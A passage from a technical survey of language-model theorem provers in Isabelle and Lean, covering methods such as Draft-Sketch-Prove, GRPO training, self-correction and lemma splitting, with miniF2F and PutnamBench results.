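  then have "gcd (7*n + 1) 1 = 1"                (* gap 3 *)
  then have "gcd (21*n + 4) (14*n + 3) = 1"      (* gap 4: the real work *)
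  then show ?thesis                              (* gap 5: restates the claim *)
qed
```

In the **Prove** step, the software tries the 11 tactics on each gap, and then Sledgehammer. Simple tactics close every gap except the fourth, where the outline goes straight from the two divisions to the conclusion. To close that one, Sledgehammer has to find about ten library facts, including one about how a gcd behaves when a multiple of one number is added to the other. The whole attempt fails if any gap stays open.

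The human proof of the same problem did not lead to a formal one. It used the textbook notation (a, b) for the gcd, and Codex copied the notation into an outline. Isabelle parses (a, b) as an ordered pair, so the first claim became (21n + 4, 14n + 3) = (7n + 1, 14n + 3), which is false.

Jiang and colleagues collected English statements and solutions for all 488 problems and allowed 100 outlines per problem. All 100 outlines started from the same text when a human wrote the proof, but each started from a different draft when a model wrote the proofs.

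| What the system used | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Tactics and Sledgehammer only | 18.0% | 20.9% |
| Outlines without any informal proof | 38.9% | 34.0% |
| Drafts by Codex | 40.6% | 35.3% |
| Drafts by Minerva, 62 billion parameters | 43.9% | 37.7% |
| Drafts by Minerva, 540 billion parameters | 42.6% | 38.9% |
| Human proofs | 42.6% | 39.3% |
| Human proofs, no comments in the outlines | 37.7% | 36.5% |
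| Human proofs, no gaps: Codex writes every step | 32.8% | 30.3% |

Most of the improvement over plain automation comes from the outline. On the test set, outlines that Codex wrote without seeing an informal proof add 13 points. Giving it an informal proof written by a human adds another 5, while one drafted by Codex adds only about 1. Removing the automation lowers the score by 9 points, more than removing the informal proof does. Removing the comments, which are snippets of the informal proof that Codex copies above the matching formal lines, lowers it by 2.8 points.

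A flawed draft can still lead to a formal proof. The team read 50 Minerva drafts that had done so and found mistakes in 21, including five that were nonsense. In 13 of these cases the automation could do without the draft, and in the other eight Codex skipped or repaired the mistake. Variety among drafts also seems to help. With 200 outlines per problem, model drafts led to formal proofs for 209 of the 488 problems, compared with 203 for human proofs.

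Starting from a human proof is easier than proving a theorem from scratch, so the 38.9% score with Minerva is the better measure of unaided proving, although the system still saw the problem in English as well as its formal statement.

### From 39% to above 50%

The next improvements kept the outline and the automation but changed other parts of the method. Zhao, Li and Kong (2023), in *Decomposing the Enigma*, rewrote the informal proofs in 61 worked examples for the prompt as lists of subgoals, using ChatGPT and Isabelle to refine them until each subgoal was a usable step. Fewer than five examples fit into a prompt on average, so they also trained a small model to choose which ones to show and in what order. The full system reached 45.5% on miniF2F-test, compared with 44.3% with the subgoals alone and 38.5% with neither change, so most of the improvement came from rewriting the proofs.

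DSP does not reuse what it proved on earlier problems. *LEGO-Prover* (2023) describes a system that saves its lemmas. ChatGPT proves useful lemmas before the main theorem, and the ones that Isabelle accepts go into a library for later problems. A second process rewrites them in more general forms. The library grew to more than 22,000 lemmas. With 100 attempts per problem, the system proved 50.0% of the test set using informal proofs written by humans and 45.5% using informal proofs written by GPT-4. On the validation set, with 50 attempts per problem, removing the library lowered the score from 50.4% to 47.1%.

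Those 100 attempts do not include the many calls used to improve the library. The team ran eight library processes for every three that worked on proofs. The attempts are also not independent, because a lemma from one problem can help with another.

Outlines also fail because of small mistakes that a program can fix. *Lyra* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a number x that leaves remainder 4 when divided by 19. The model correctly writes that x = 19 · (x div 19) + 4, but picks a tactic that can't prove it. Lyra replaces the failed tactic with Sledgehammer or one of the usual 11 tactics, and `arith` proves the step. If the proof still fails, GPT-4 gets Isabelle's error message and tries again, up to four times before starting afresh.

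With human proofs, Lyra reached 47.1% on the test set at 100 attempts and 51.2% at 200. With GPT-4's proofs, it reached 47.9% at 200. Replacing tactics raised the 200-attempt score with human proofs from 42.6% to 45.9%. Error messages alone raised it only to 43.0%, apparently because revising an outline helps little if its easy steps still fail. The two together raised it to 51.2%.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *ProofAug*, addressed a problem that runs through all of these systems. A rough outline may leave gaps that are too hard for the automation, while a detailed proof has more places to go wrong. ProofAug starts with the detailed proof and makes it rougher only where necessary:

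1. A model with 7 billion parameters writes a complete proof.
2. The software runs it in Isabelle and replaces the parts that fail with gaps.
3. The automation tries to close each gap.
4. If it can't, the software deletes the block around the gap and tries to prove that block's claim directly. It repeats this, moving outwards, until something works or the whole theorem is one gap and the automation fails on that too.

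| System | Informal proofs | Attempts per problem | miniF2F-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSP | Minerva | 100 | 38.9% |
| DSP | human | 100 | 39.3% |
| Subgoal examples | model-written subgoals | 100 | 45.5% |
| LEGO-Prover | GPT-4 | 100 | 45.5% |
| LEGO-Prover | human | 100 | 50.0% |
| Lyra | human | 100 | 47.1% |
| Lyra | human | 200 | 51.2% |
| ProofAug | human | 100 | 52.5% |
| ProofAug, several prompts pooled | human or none | about 1,400 | 61.9% |

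ProofAug's paper gives the budget in the last row as 1,700 queries in one place and about 1,400 in another. The team also reported 66.0% with up to 2,100 queries, but on a version of miniF2F in which it had corrected faulty statements. Versions also differ between other rows of the table, with DSP tested on the original statements and LEGO-Prover on an updated set.

Better methods account for only part of the rise in scores. When Liu and colleagues reran plain DSP with their own model, prompts and Isabelle setup, it scored 49.2% at 100 attempts, 10 points above the original result. ProofAug's new procedure added another 3.3 points. The procedure helps more with fewer attempts, raising the single-attempt score from 28.7% to 36.5%.

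### Why the leading work moved to Lean

In 2022 Jiang, Welleck and their co-authors gave three reasons for choosing Isabelle: its large body of proofs, its readable style built from intermediate claims, and Sledgehammer. By early 2025 Isabelle was slightly behind Lean. ProofAug scored 61.9%, while the best Lean prover listed in the same paper scored 65.9%. Later that year the second version of BFS-Prover passed 95% in Lean.

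The Isabelle papers record this gap but don't really explain why other groups chose Lean. Liu and colleagues suggest that faulty statements in the Isabelle half of the benchmark may partly explain the lower scores. Correcting them gained about 4 points, with extra queries, so the faulty statements can't account for much of what followed.

A difference in tools is better documented. Ren and Li (2026), in *Isabelle Pool Server*, note that training a prover requires checking thousands of steps an hour, and that Lean has shared services for this, including Kimina Lean Server. Isabelle's editors each serve one person, and its provers have mostly relied on add-on software that runs one Isabelle process per worker. Users who want to run many copies of the standard add-on are instructed to install Isabelle separately for each copy, and each installation takes up 35 gigabytes with the Archive included.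 Ren and Li do not say that this led anyone to switch to Lean, though it would have been a good reason to do so.

Two researchers who co-authored Lyra later worked on Lean projects. Haiming Wang worked on Kimina Lean Server, and Huajian Xin worked on the prover DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5.

Other explanations for the move from Isabelle to Lean are conjecture. Sledgehammer probably became less of an advantage as models learned to write small steps themselves. Lean 4 also supports proofs made of intermediate claims, and ProofAug's method carried over to it, raising a small Lean prover from 44.3% to 50.4% at pass@1. Many later Lean systems kept the practice of planning in ordinary language before writing formal code. Once most published scores were in Lean, new groups had an obvious reason to use it too.

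### Isabelle on PutnamBench

There are few results on PutnamBench's Isabelle statements. Most of the systems above are older than the benchmark, and ProofAug's main experiments use miniF2F. Work in Isabelle continues, however. *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026), for example, describes AI agents that use Sledgehammer to formalize proofs about programming languages.

Ren and Li published their paper in November 2026, three months after Aleph finished the Lean version. It mainly describes a service that lets many programs share a pool of running Isabelle sessions. In an appendix, they report results on competition problems from two agents that used the service, one writing proofs and the other reviewing them. Both agents ran on the model DeepSeek V4 Pro. A problem counted as solved only if the file contained the target theorem and no placeholders, and Isabelle could build the complete file.

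| Problem | Review rounds | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Putnam 2023 A1 | 2 | 3.3 hours |
| Putnam 2023 B5 | 5 | 14.3 hours |
| IMO 2026, problem 1 | 1 | 4.2 hours |

The agents also "solved" Putnam 2023 B6, but Ren and Li left it out because the benchmark's Isabelle statement is degenerate. They call the exercise an anecdote. The agents ran only once on each problem, and results from a few problems and one model reflect the agents and their prompts as much as the service. With a faster version of the service, the IMO problem later took about half as long, but a rule in the prompt had also changed between the two runs.

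## Writing whole proofs and learning from the checker

Draft, Sketch, and Prove had a language model write a complete outline and used Isabelle's automation to fill the gaps. From 2024, most open Lean provers used whole-proof generation, in which the model reads the formal statement and writes every tactic in one output. Lean then checks the result, and if the proof fails, the model starts again from scratch.

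A step-by-step prover receives the remaining goals after each tactic, but a model writing a whole proof has to infer them. Xin, Ren and colleagues (2024) point out in *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* that one wrong guess about the current goal can ruin the rest of the proof.

In return, the software becomes much simpler, because it has no queue of goals to manage and runs Lean once per proof instead of once per tactic. The Numina and Kimi teams needed only 640 processor cores to check proofs while training *Kimina-Prover Preview* (2025), while earlier provers typically needed thousands. A model that writes one long output can also reason in ordinary language before it writes any code, which became more important as the models improved.

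### Lean's verdict as a reward

These provers learn partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on scores for its own outputs. For many tasks the score comes from a second model, which can be wrong. Here Lean supplies it. The reward for proof i is

rᵢ = 1 if Lean accepts the proof, and 0 if it does not

A common way to use this reward is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of G proofs, y₁ to y_G, for the same theorem x. Each proof's advantage is its reward minus the group's average:

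Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_G) / G

A basic version of the update then changes the model's parameters θ by

Δθ = η · [A₁ · ∇log π(y₁|x) + … + A_G · ∇log π(y_G|x)] / G

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model writes proof y for theorem x, ∇ gives the direction of change in θ that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest, and η sets the step size. The update makes proofs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

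If the model writes eight proofs of a theorem and Lean accepts two, the average reward is 0.25, so each accepted proof has an advantage of 0.75 and each rejected proof has an advantage of −0.25. An accepted proof counts for more when successes are rare. Its advantage would be 0.875 if it were the only one accepted, but 0.125 if seven were accepted. If all eight fail or all eight pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that theorem.

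Developers therefore choose training problems that the model solves some of the time. Xin, Ren and colleagues kept about 4,500 such theorems and sampled 32 proof attempts for each. Expert iteration retrains only on accepted proofs, whereas GRPO also uses the rejected ones. GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group, so it doesn't need a separate critic model to estimate a baseline.

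Standard GRPO also divides the advantages by their standard deviation within the group, which would turn 0.75 and −0.25 into about 1.73 and −0.58. Many variants add a penalty that keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself.

### Translated problems in bulk

Such training needs many formal statements. Xin, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeek-Prover*, collected 869,659 school and undergraduate problems from the web and had a model with 7 billion parameters translate them into Lean. The model then graded its own translations, and the team dropped the ones the model rated "fair" or "poor".

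A second filter removed statements with contradictory assumptions, which the model found by trying to derive a contradiction from the assumptions alone. One translation assumed that z² = −1, z³ = −1 and z⁶ = 1 for every complex number z. This is false, and anything follows from a false assumption, so a prover could "prove" the conclusion without doing any mathematics.

The filters left 712,073 statements, of which at least 20% were still wrong. The prover therefore worked on each statement and its negation at the same time and stopped when it proved either one. The team retrained the model on the results and repeated the process, eventually collecting about 8 million statements with proofs. Over these rounds, the score on miniF2F-test at pass@128 rose from 34.0% to 46.3%.

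In a separate comparison, training on Mathlib's proofs gave 31.2%, while training on proofs of translated problems gave 42.6%. The translated set contained 13 times as much text, so the comparison is weak evidence about quality. Adding more proofs had diminishing returns, with 1,000 proofs giving 24.2%, 100,000 giving 37.7%, and the full 8 million giving 40.2%. More attempts didn't help much either, raising the final model's score from 46.3% with 64 attempts to 50.0% with 65,536.

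DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 added ordinary-language reasoning to the proofs as comments, then applied reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raised the share of problems solved within 128 attempts (pass@128) only from 50.4% to 51.6%. With 102,400 attempts the gain was somewhat larger, from 57.4% to 60.2%, which suggests that training did more than make already likely proofs more likely.

Xin, Ren and colleagues also combined whole proofs with search. Their software cut a failed proof at its first error, added Lean's current goal as a comment, and had the model continue from there. A tree search chose which partial proof to extend, with a bonus for reaching new goals. At 3,200 attempts, the search made almost no difference (55.0% against 54.9% without it). At 102,400 attempts, it added 2.5 points. The best run used twice as many attempts and two kinds of prompt, and reached 63.5%. DeepSeek's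 next prover dropped the tree search.

Neither model's paper reports a PutnamBench score. The first model came out before the benchmark, and V1.5 was tested on miniF2F and ProofNet, a set of textbook exercises. Goedel-Prover-SFT, from February 2025, does have a PutnamBench score. *Bourbaki* (2025), which introduces another prover, describes Goedel-Prover-SFT's training as large-scale expert iteration, with each prover in a sequence learning from the proofs of the previous ones. Goedel-Prover-SFT reached 57.6% on miniF2F-test with 32 attempts per problem and 64.7% with 25,600. On PutnamBench, it solved 6 of 644 problems with 32 attempts and 7 with 512.

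### A model that invents conjectures

Even a large collection of statements eventually runs out of problems of suitable difficulty. Dong and Ma (2025) addressed this in *STP* with a Self-play Theorem Prover, which uses one model as both conjecturer and prover. The model proposes new theorems, often variants of known ones, and tries to prove them along with the original statements.

Training steers the conjecturer towards theorems that the current prover can only just prove, so the exercises get harder as the prover improves. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) notes that existing theory of self-play doesn't cover this setup, because that theory is mostly about opponents in a game, whereas the conjecturer and prover cooperate.

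Dong and Ma report that their prover solved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook, a large set of machine-translated problems, compared with 13.1% for the best earlier result from expert iteration. With 3,200 attempts, it scored 65.0% on miniF2F-test and solved 8 of 644 PutnamBench problems, only one more than Goedel-Prover-SFT. Later comparisons list 67.6% on miniF2F-test with 25,600 attempts. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) reports that the invented theorems tend to cluster around a few topics even when the starting statements are varied. Self-play can produce exercises of the right difficulty that don't cover the range of mathematics in PutnamBench.

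### Long reasoning before the code

The models described so far wrote fairly short outputs. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, for example, had a limit of 2,048 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Kimina-Prover Preview, a 72-billion-parameter model released in April 2025, instead writes a long passage of reasoning that alternates between ordinary language and pieces of Lean code, then assembles the pieces into a final proof.

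To get examples of this style, the Numina and Kimi teams gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet matching informal and formal proofs and had it write the reasoning connecting them, which produced about 20,000 examples. They then used reinforcement learning, with 1,000 problems per round and eight attempts at each.

Early in training, the format tended to collapse. To counter this, the teams required the Lean pieces in the reasoning to cover at least 60% of the final code, and randomly discarded half of the samples that would have pushed the model away from an output. As training went on, average output grew from about 2,500 tokens to over 10,000, and pass@32 on miniF2F-test rose from 61.8% to 68.9%. The full model reached 80.7% with 8,192 attempts.

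BFS-Prover, the best step-by-step system in the teams' comparison, had reached 70.8% with a budget of about 2.5 million sampled tactics per problem. Kimina-Prover came close with 32 proofs per problem. The difference in compute is smaller than the difference in sample counts, because each of Kimina-Prover's 32 outputs is thousands of tokens long and comes from a model ten times the size.

The reasoning also changed the proofs. Problem 5 of the 1968 IMO gives a function f and a positive number a such that

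f(x + a) = 1/2 + √(f(x) − f(x)²)

for every x, and asks for a proof that f is periodic. Kimina-Prover first proved that f(x) always lies between 0 and 1, then proposed 2a as the period. It next proved the intermediate claim

f(x + a) − f(x + a)² = (f(x) − 1/2)²

Applying the original equation once more gives f(x + 2a) = 1/2 + √((f(x) − 1/2)²). Since f(x) is at least 1/2, the square root is f(x) − 1/2, and the right-hand side simplifies to f(x). No publicly released model had solved this problem before. Unlike BFS-Prover's single call to `nlinarith`, the proof depends on intermediate claims that the model had to find on its own.

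DeepSeek-Prover-V2 appeared the same month and made intermediate claims part of the training. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, describe the procedure:

1. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model, plans a proof in ordinary language and writes a Lean outline. Each intermediate claim begins with the keyword `have` and ends in `sorry`.
2. The software turns each claim into a separate theorem, which can use the earlier claims as assumptions.
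3. A smaller prover with 7 billion parameters tries to prove these theorems.
4. If it proves them all, the software combines the proofs into a proof of the original problem and attaches DeepSeek-V3's reasoning.

The team kept the combined proofs of problems that the small prover could not solve in one go, which gave a few hundred examples of a plan leading to a complete formal proof. The team also used the separate claims as training problems, both with and without the earlier claims as assumptions.

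The team then trained the model by reinforcement learning, using GRPO with 32 proofs per theorem. Early on, the model often planned one set of lemmas and wrote a proof with another, so the team added a penalty for leaving out planned lemmas. They report that this improved accuracy, especially on theorems that need several steps.

The larger version, with 671 billion parameters, scored 82.4% on miniF2F-test at pass@32 and 88.9% with 8,192 attempts. With reasoning off, it scored 73.8% at pass@32. Ren, Shao and colleagues reported that it solved 22 of PutnamBench's 658 problems with 32 attempts, 33 with 128 and 49 with 1,024. A later comparison lists 47 solved.

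### Goedel-Prover-V2

That comparison comes from *Goedel-Prover-V2* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025), which describes two much smaller models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters. Both first learned from proofs written by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, so they gained some of the larger model's ability. Lin and colleagues then made three main changes.

**Graded problems.** In a sample of statements that the first Goedel-Prover data set had left unsolved, more than 80% were mistranslated. The team trained a better translator, which got 228 of 300 test problems right, compared with 161 for Kimina's. They then generated new problems close to the prover's current level. When a proof attempt failed, they used a Lean command to extract the goals still open, which became easier exercises. A general-purpose model also wrote simpler versions of unsolved problems and harder versions of solved ones. Some of the new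 statements were false, so the training set also included negations.

In self-correction, the model gets Lean's error messages and its own earlier reasoning when a proof fails, then writes a revised proof, up to twice per attempt. Half of the reinforcement learning inputs were ordinary theorems and half were failed proofs to repair. Self-correction raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score on miniF2F-test from 88.1% to 90.4% at pass@32. An attempt with self-correction can include three complete proofs, so the two scores don't compare equal numbers of proofs. Without correction, the model needed 128 attempts to reach 90.5%.

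The model scored clearly lower when the team withheld the error messages and only told it to try again. With more room for reasoning and up to five revisions, it reached 92.7% at pass@32, slightly above the 92.2% it got from 8,192 attempts without correction.

**Checkpoint averaging.** Late in training, pass@1 kept rising while pass@32 fell. The model was becoming more reliable on problems it could already solve, but its attempts were becoming too similar to catch the others. Lin and colleagues mixed the parameters of the trained model, θ, with those of the model before training, θ₀:

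θ_mix = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ

where α is between 0 and 1. An intermediate mix gave the best pass@32. The team averaged after each main stage of training and used the result as the starting point for the next.

The 8-billion-parameter model scored 84.6% at pass@32, more than the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2. On PutnamBench, the larger Goedel model solved 43 problems with 32 attempts, 57 with self-correction, and 86 with self-correction and 184 attempts. *Gödel's Poetry* (2025) describes a system that uses the model to attempt direct proofs and splits a theorem into parts when those attempts fail.

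### Why PutnamBench stayed below 15%

The table gives each model's scores with the number of attempts in parentheses. The last three models' scores come from a copy of miniF2F in which the Kimina team had corrected eight unprovable statements, so they aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

| Model | miniF2F-test, few attempts | miniF2F-test, many attempts | PutnamBench problems solved |
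|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover | 46.3% (64) | 50.0% (65,536) | – |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, no tree search | 50.0% (32) | 60.2% (102,400) | – |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 57.6% (32) | 64.7% (25,600) | 7 (512) |
| Self-play Theorem Prover | 61.2% (128) | 67.6% (25,600) | 8 (3,200) |
| Kimina-Prover Preview, 72B | 68.9% (32) | 80.7% (8,192) | 10 (192), 7B version |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 671B | 82.4% (32) | 88.9% (8,192) | 47 (1,024) |
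| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32B | 88.1% (32) | 92.2% (8,192) | 43 (32) |
| The same with self-correction | 90.4% (32) | 92.6% (1,024) | 86 (184) |

By August 2025 the best open models had little left to gain on miniF2F. Goedel-Prover-V2 solved one more problem with 8,192 attempts than with 1,024. On PutnamBench, however, it solved only 86 of the 644 problems in the version it was tested on, or 13%. OProver-32B, a later open model that also revises its proofs after errors, shows a similar gap. FriendliAI's *OProver 32B* page lists 93.3% on miniF2F and 11.3% on PutnamBench, both at pass@32.

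Part of the explanation is that most of miniF2F is easy. With 8,192 attempts, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 128 of the 130 test problems from the MATH dataset, but only 10 of the 20 from the IMO. Lean's solvers can prove many of the steps in school algebra problems. For instance, the first DeepSeek-Prover proved that 1 + nx ≤ (1 + x)ⁿ for x > −1 and positive whole numbers n. Its proof used induction, a call to the simplifier and a call to `nlinarith` with the hint that x² is not negative.

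Xin, Ren and colleagues noticed that this model often strung together powerful tactics where a solution in ordinary language would spell out each deduction. Such a proof can work without intermediate lemmas, but if the tactics fail, there are no intermediate results to build on. Putnam problems usually need several separate ideas, and changes that helped models plan or repair longer proofs had a larger effect on PutnamBench than on miniF2F. With 1,024 attempts per problem, reasoning before writing code raised the large DeepSeek-Prover-V2 from 76.7% to 86.6% on miniF2F and from 16 solved problems to 49 on PutnamBench. Self-correction increased Goedel-Prover-V2's PutnamBench total by a third.

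DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter version is an exception, solving 23 PutnamBench problems without reasoning and 11 with it. Ren, Shao and colleagues link many of its unusual successes to a technique involving Lean's theorems about cardinal numbers. Some DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proofs from that time passed only because of the Lean bug that Rute described, so the count of 23 may be too high.

The mathematics in PutnamBench is also less familiar to the provers. DeepSeek-Prover-V2's training data came mostly from high-school mathematics, and the Kimina team left out geometry and combinatorics because they are hard to translate into Lean. More than a third of PutnamBench involves analysis. Unfamiliar subjects can't explain the whole gap, however. With 1,024 attempts, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 37.1% of the ProofNet test problems, which come from undergraduate textbooks, but only 7% of PutnamBench. Putnam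 problems combine undergraduate subjects with competition difficulty, and either one is enough to bring scores far below those on miniF2F. OProver-32B, for example, solved 33.2% of ProofNet and 22.8% of a set of olympiad problems.

DeepSeek widened the difference between the benchmarks by training its models on miniF2F's validation half, which has no equivalent in PutnamBench. The reward also helps little with very hard problems. If a model proves a theorem once in 10,000 attempts, a group of 32 attempts has about a 0.3% chance of containing a success. When a group has no success, its advantages are almost always all zero, so the problem contributes almost nothing to training.

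Seed-Prover, a ByteDance system from the same summer, solved 331 PutnamBench problems. Lin and colleagues note that its computing budget was unclear and probably much larger than theirs. It also used extensive search and repeated revision on each problem, rather than only sampling whole proofs.

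## Splitting a theorem into lemmas

In August 2025, Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 86 PutnamBench problems by writing whole proofs and correcting them. A month later, a system that included the same model solved 462. It broke each hard theorem into lemmas, smaller statements that together imply the theorem, and proved them one at a time. Most of the leading provers since then have used lemmas this way in some form.

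These systems begin much as Draft, Sketch, and Prove did in Isabelle, with an informal draft and a formal sketch. Their sketch is a Lean file containing unproved lemmas and a main proof that uses them, and Lean checks that the theorem follows from the lemmas. The main addition is that when the prover fails on a lemma, the system treats it as a new theorem, with its own draft and sketch, and splits it again. Once every lemma has a proof, the system combines the proofs and Lean checks the complete file.

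Splitting helps because the prover no longer has to get everything right in the same attempt. Suppose a theorem needs five lemmas, and each attempt at a lemma has a 30% chance of success. An attempt at the whole proof then succeeds with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, and nine such attempts have about a 2% chance of producing a correct proof. Nine separate attempts at each lemma take about as much writing, but they prove all five with probability (1 − 0.7⁹)⁵, or about 81%. This assumes that the attempts are independent and, more importantly, that the system has already found five true lemmas, which is the hardest step.

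### A Putnam problem in five lemmas

Problem A2 of the 1999 Putnam concerns a polynomial p that is never negative for real x. The task is to prove that p is a sum of squares of polynomials. Chen, Chen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Seed-Prover 1.5*, print the sketch that their system at ByteDance produced for it. The sketch has five lemmas:

1. If p is the zero polynomial, the theorem holds.
2. If p is not zero, then p = h²q for some polynomials h and q, where q is positive everywhere.
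3. Any polynomial q that is positive everywhere is a sum of two squares, f₁² + f₂².
4. If p = h²q and q = f₁² + f₂², then p is also a sum of two squares, g₁² + g₂².
5. If p is a sum of two squares, it has the exact form that the benchmark's statement requires.

For example, p = x⁴ − 2x³ + 2x² − 2x + 1 factors as (x − 1)²(x² + 1), so h = x − 1 and q = x² + 1. Since q is already a sum of two squares, p = (x(x − 1))² + (x − 1)².

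Here are the third lemma and the main proof in Lean, slightly condensed, with shorter names and new comments:

```
lemma lemma3 (q : Polynomial ℝ) (hq : ∀ x : ℝ, q.eval x > 0) :
    ∃ f1 f2 : Polynomial ℝ, ∀ x : ℝ,
      q.eval x = (f1.eval x) ^ 2 + (f2.eval x) ^ 2 := by
  sorry                                        -- still to prove

theorem putnam_1999_a2 (p : Polynomial ℝ) (hp : ∀ x, p.eval x ≥ 0) :
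    ∃ (k : ℕ) (f : Fin k → Polynomial ℝ), k > 0 ∧
      ∀ x : ℝ, p.eval x = ∑ i : Fin k, ((f i).eval x) ^ 2 := by
  by_cases hp0 : p = 0                         -- two cases
  · exact lemma1 p hp0 hp                      -- p is zero
  · rcases lemma2 p hp hp0 with ⟨h, q, h_eq, hq_pos⟩
    rcases lemma3 q hq_pos with ⟨f1, f2, hf⟩
    rcases lemma4 p h q f1 f2 h_eq hf with ⟨g1, g2, hg⟩
    exact lemma5 p g1 g2 hg                    -- take k = 2
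```

`rcases` unpacks the objects that a lemma provides, such as h and q, so the next line can use them. The only mathematics in the main proof is the order in which it combines the lemmas.

The lemmas vary widely in difficulty. The first needs only the zero polynomial, the fourth follows from g₁ = hf₁ and g₂ = hf₂, and the fifth only requires putting two polynomials into a list. The second depends on the fact that every real root of p has even multiplicity, since p would otherwise change sign there. The third depends on the complex roots of q coming in conjugate pairs.

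If the prover failed on the third lemma, the system would draft a proof of that lemma and split it too. One natural split has two parts. First, q is a positive constant times a product of quadratics of the form (x − a)² + b². Second, a product of two sums of two squares is again a sum of two squares, because

(s² + t²)(u² + v²) = (su − tv)² + (sv + tu)²

The second part is a one-line calculation for `ring`.

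### Seed-Prover's pool of lemmas

*Seed-Prover* (Chen, Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes ByteDance's first version, from July 2025, which did not need a complete plan in advance. ByteDance trained the model to write lemmas as separate declarations before the main theorem. Earlier whole-proof models put intermediate claims inside the main proof, so one bad step made Lean reject the whole proof. Lean can check each separate lemma on its own. For each hard problem, the system keeps a pool of proved lemmas from all its attempts, so a lemma from a failed attempt can help complete another attempt.

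The system has three settings. On the light setting, the model makes 8 to 16 attempts and revises each one 8 to 16 times, using Lean's error messages and its own summaries of what went wrong. This takes an hour or two. It was enough to prove problem 2 of the 2022 IMO, which the same model otherwise needed 8,192 attempts to prove.

The medium setting adds a second loop. Whenever the main attempt leaves a difficult lemma unproved, the system runs the light procedure on that lemma alone, then uses any results in the main proof. Some of the proofs produced this way exceed 1,000 lines.

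On the heavy setting, the system first generates about 5,000 conjectures about the problem without committing to a strategy. For an equation about an unknown function, it might conjecture that the function is increasing, is periodic, or never takes the same value twice. The prover then tries to prove or disprove each conjecture. After several days, the system has collected thousands of facts, and it passes a few hundred of the most promising to the medium procedure. The ByteDance team found that the lemmas the model rarely managed to prove were often the crucial ones.

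Seed-Prover solved 201 of 657 PutnamBench problems on the light setting and 331 with the medium setting added (329 in some listings). It solved 99.6% of miniF2F-test, and the one remaining problem, from the 2007 IMO shortlist, went unsolved on the heavy setting too. Some of the hardest problems it solved came from the AMC school contests. These are fairly easy on paper but involve counting a polynomial's roots or relating them to its coefficients, which is awkward in Lean.

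### Hilbert's division of labour

Seed-Prover depends on a specialised model that only ByteDance has. Varambally, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Hilbert*, got further by combining models that already existed. General-purpose models were good at informal mathematics but poor at long Lean proofs, and the specialised provers had the opposite weakness. Hilbert gives each the work it does best and has four components:

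- The **reasoner** is a general-purpose model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in the best version. It writes informal proofs and sketches, and repairs them.
- The **prover** is a specialised Lean model, such as Goedel-Prover-V2.
- The **verifier** is Lean itself, running as a service.
- The **retriever** searches Mathlib for theorems by meaning.

The prover first tries four times to prove the theorem directly. If all four attempts fail, the reasoner looks up useful theorems, writes an informal proof and turns it into a sketch. It then rewrites every intermediate claim as an independent theorem, and Lean checks that these theorems together imply the original one. Work on the lemmas begins only after this check succeeds.

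Each lemma goes through up to four stages. First, the prover tries it four times, because the prover takes little compute to run. If that fails, the reasoner judges whether the lemma is true, and if it judges the lemma false, the system returns to the sketch. Otherwise, the reasoner tries to write a short proof, with help from the retriever and Lean's error messages. It stops when a failed proof exceeds 30 lines, since a long failure suggests that the lemma needs splitting. In the last stage, the system repeats the whole procedure on the lemma, up to five levels deep.

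Problem 4 of the 2002 AMC 12B shows what one level of splitting can do. The sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/7 + 1/n is an integer, and the prover has to show that n = 42. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had failed on this problem in thousands of attempts. Hilbert's sketch first rewrites the sum as (41n + 42)/(42n), so 41n + 42 = k · 42n for some positive integer k. If k were 2 or more, 41n + 42 would be at least 84n, which is impossible for n ≥ 1. So k = 1, which gives n = 42.

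Hilbert solved 99.2% of miniF2F-test and 462 of 660 PutnamBench problems. Its PutnamBench proofs averaged 1,454 lines, and the longest had more than 15,000, which was more than any whole-proof model of the time could have written in one output.

When Varambally and colleagues replaced Gemini with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the PutnamBench total fell from 462 to 88. The prover was the same in both versions. With the weaker reasoner, all of Hilbert's machinery did about as well as Goedel-Prover-V2 on its own. The team also recorded where failed problems came to an end, in runs with a single attempt per problem:

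| Last stage before failure | gpt-oss-120b | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a sketch | 497 | 79 |
| Assembling the main proof from the lemmas | 68 | 81 |
| Proving the remaining lemmas | 6 | 130 |

The open model seldom produced a usable sketch, so most of its failures came before it had a valid set of lemmas to prove. Gemini usually found a plan, and its most common failure was a lemma that neither model could prove. The choice of prover made much less difference on miniF2F, where replacing Goedel-Prover-V2 with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model lowered the score only from 99.2% to 98.4%.

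### Repairing a bad plan

A sketch can pass Lean's check and still be useless, because the theorem can follow from a false lemma. Lean's conventions make false lemmas easy to write. For example, division by zero gives 0, and so does 2 − 3 in the natural numbers, so a formula that is correct on paper can fail in Lean for one unusual value.

The second version of Seed-Prover therefore has a separate model just for writing sketches. The team trained it by reinforcement learning with the reward

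R = 1 if N ≥ 3, Lean accepts the sketch, and S ≥ 0.7; otherwise R = −1

N is the number of lemmas and S is a quality score from another language model. A single false lemma is enough to reject the sketch. The scoring model also rejects sketches in which one lemma restates the theorem, since these pass Lean's check without making the problem easier.

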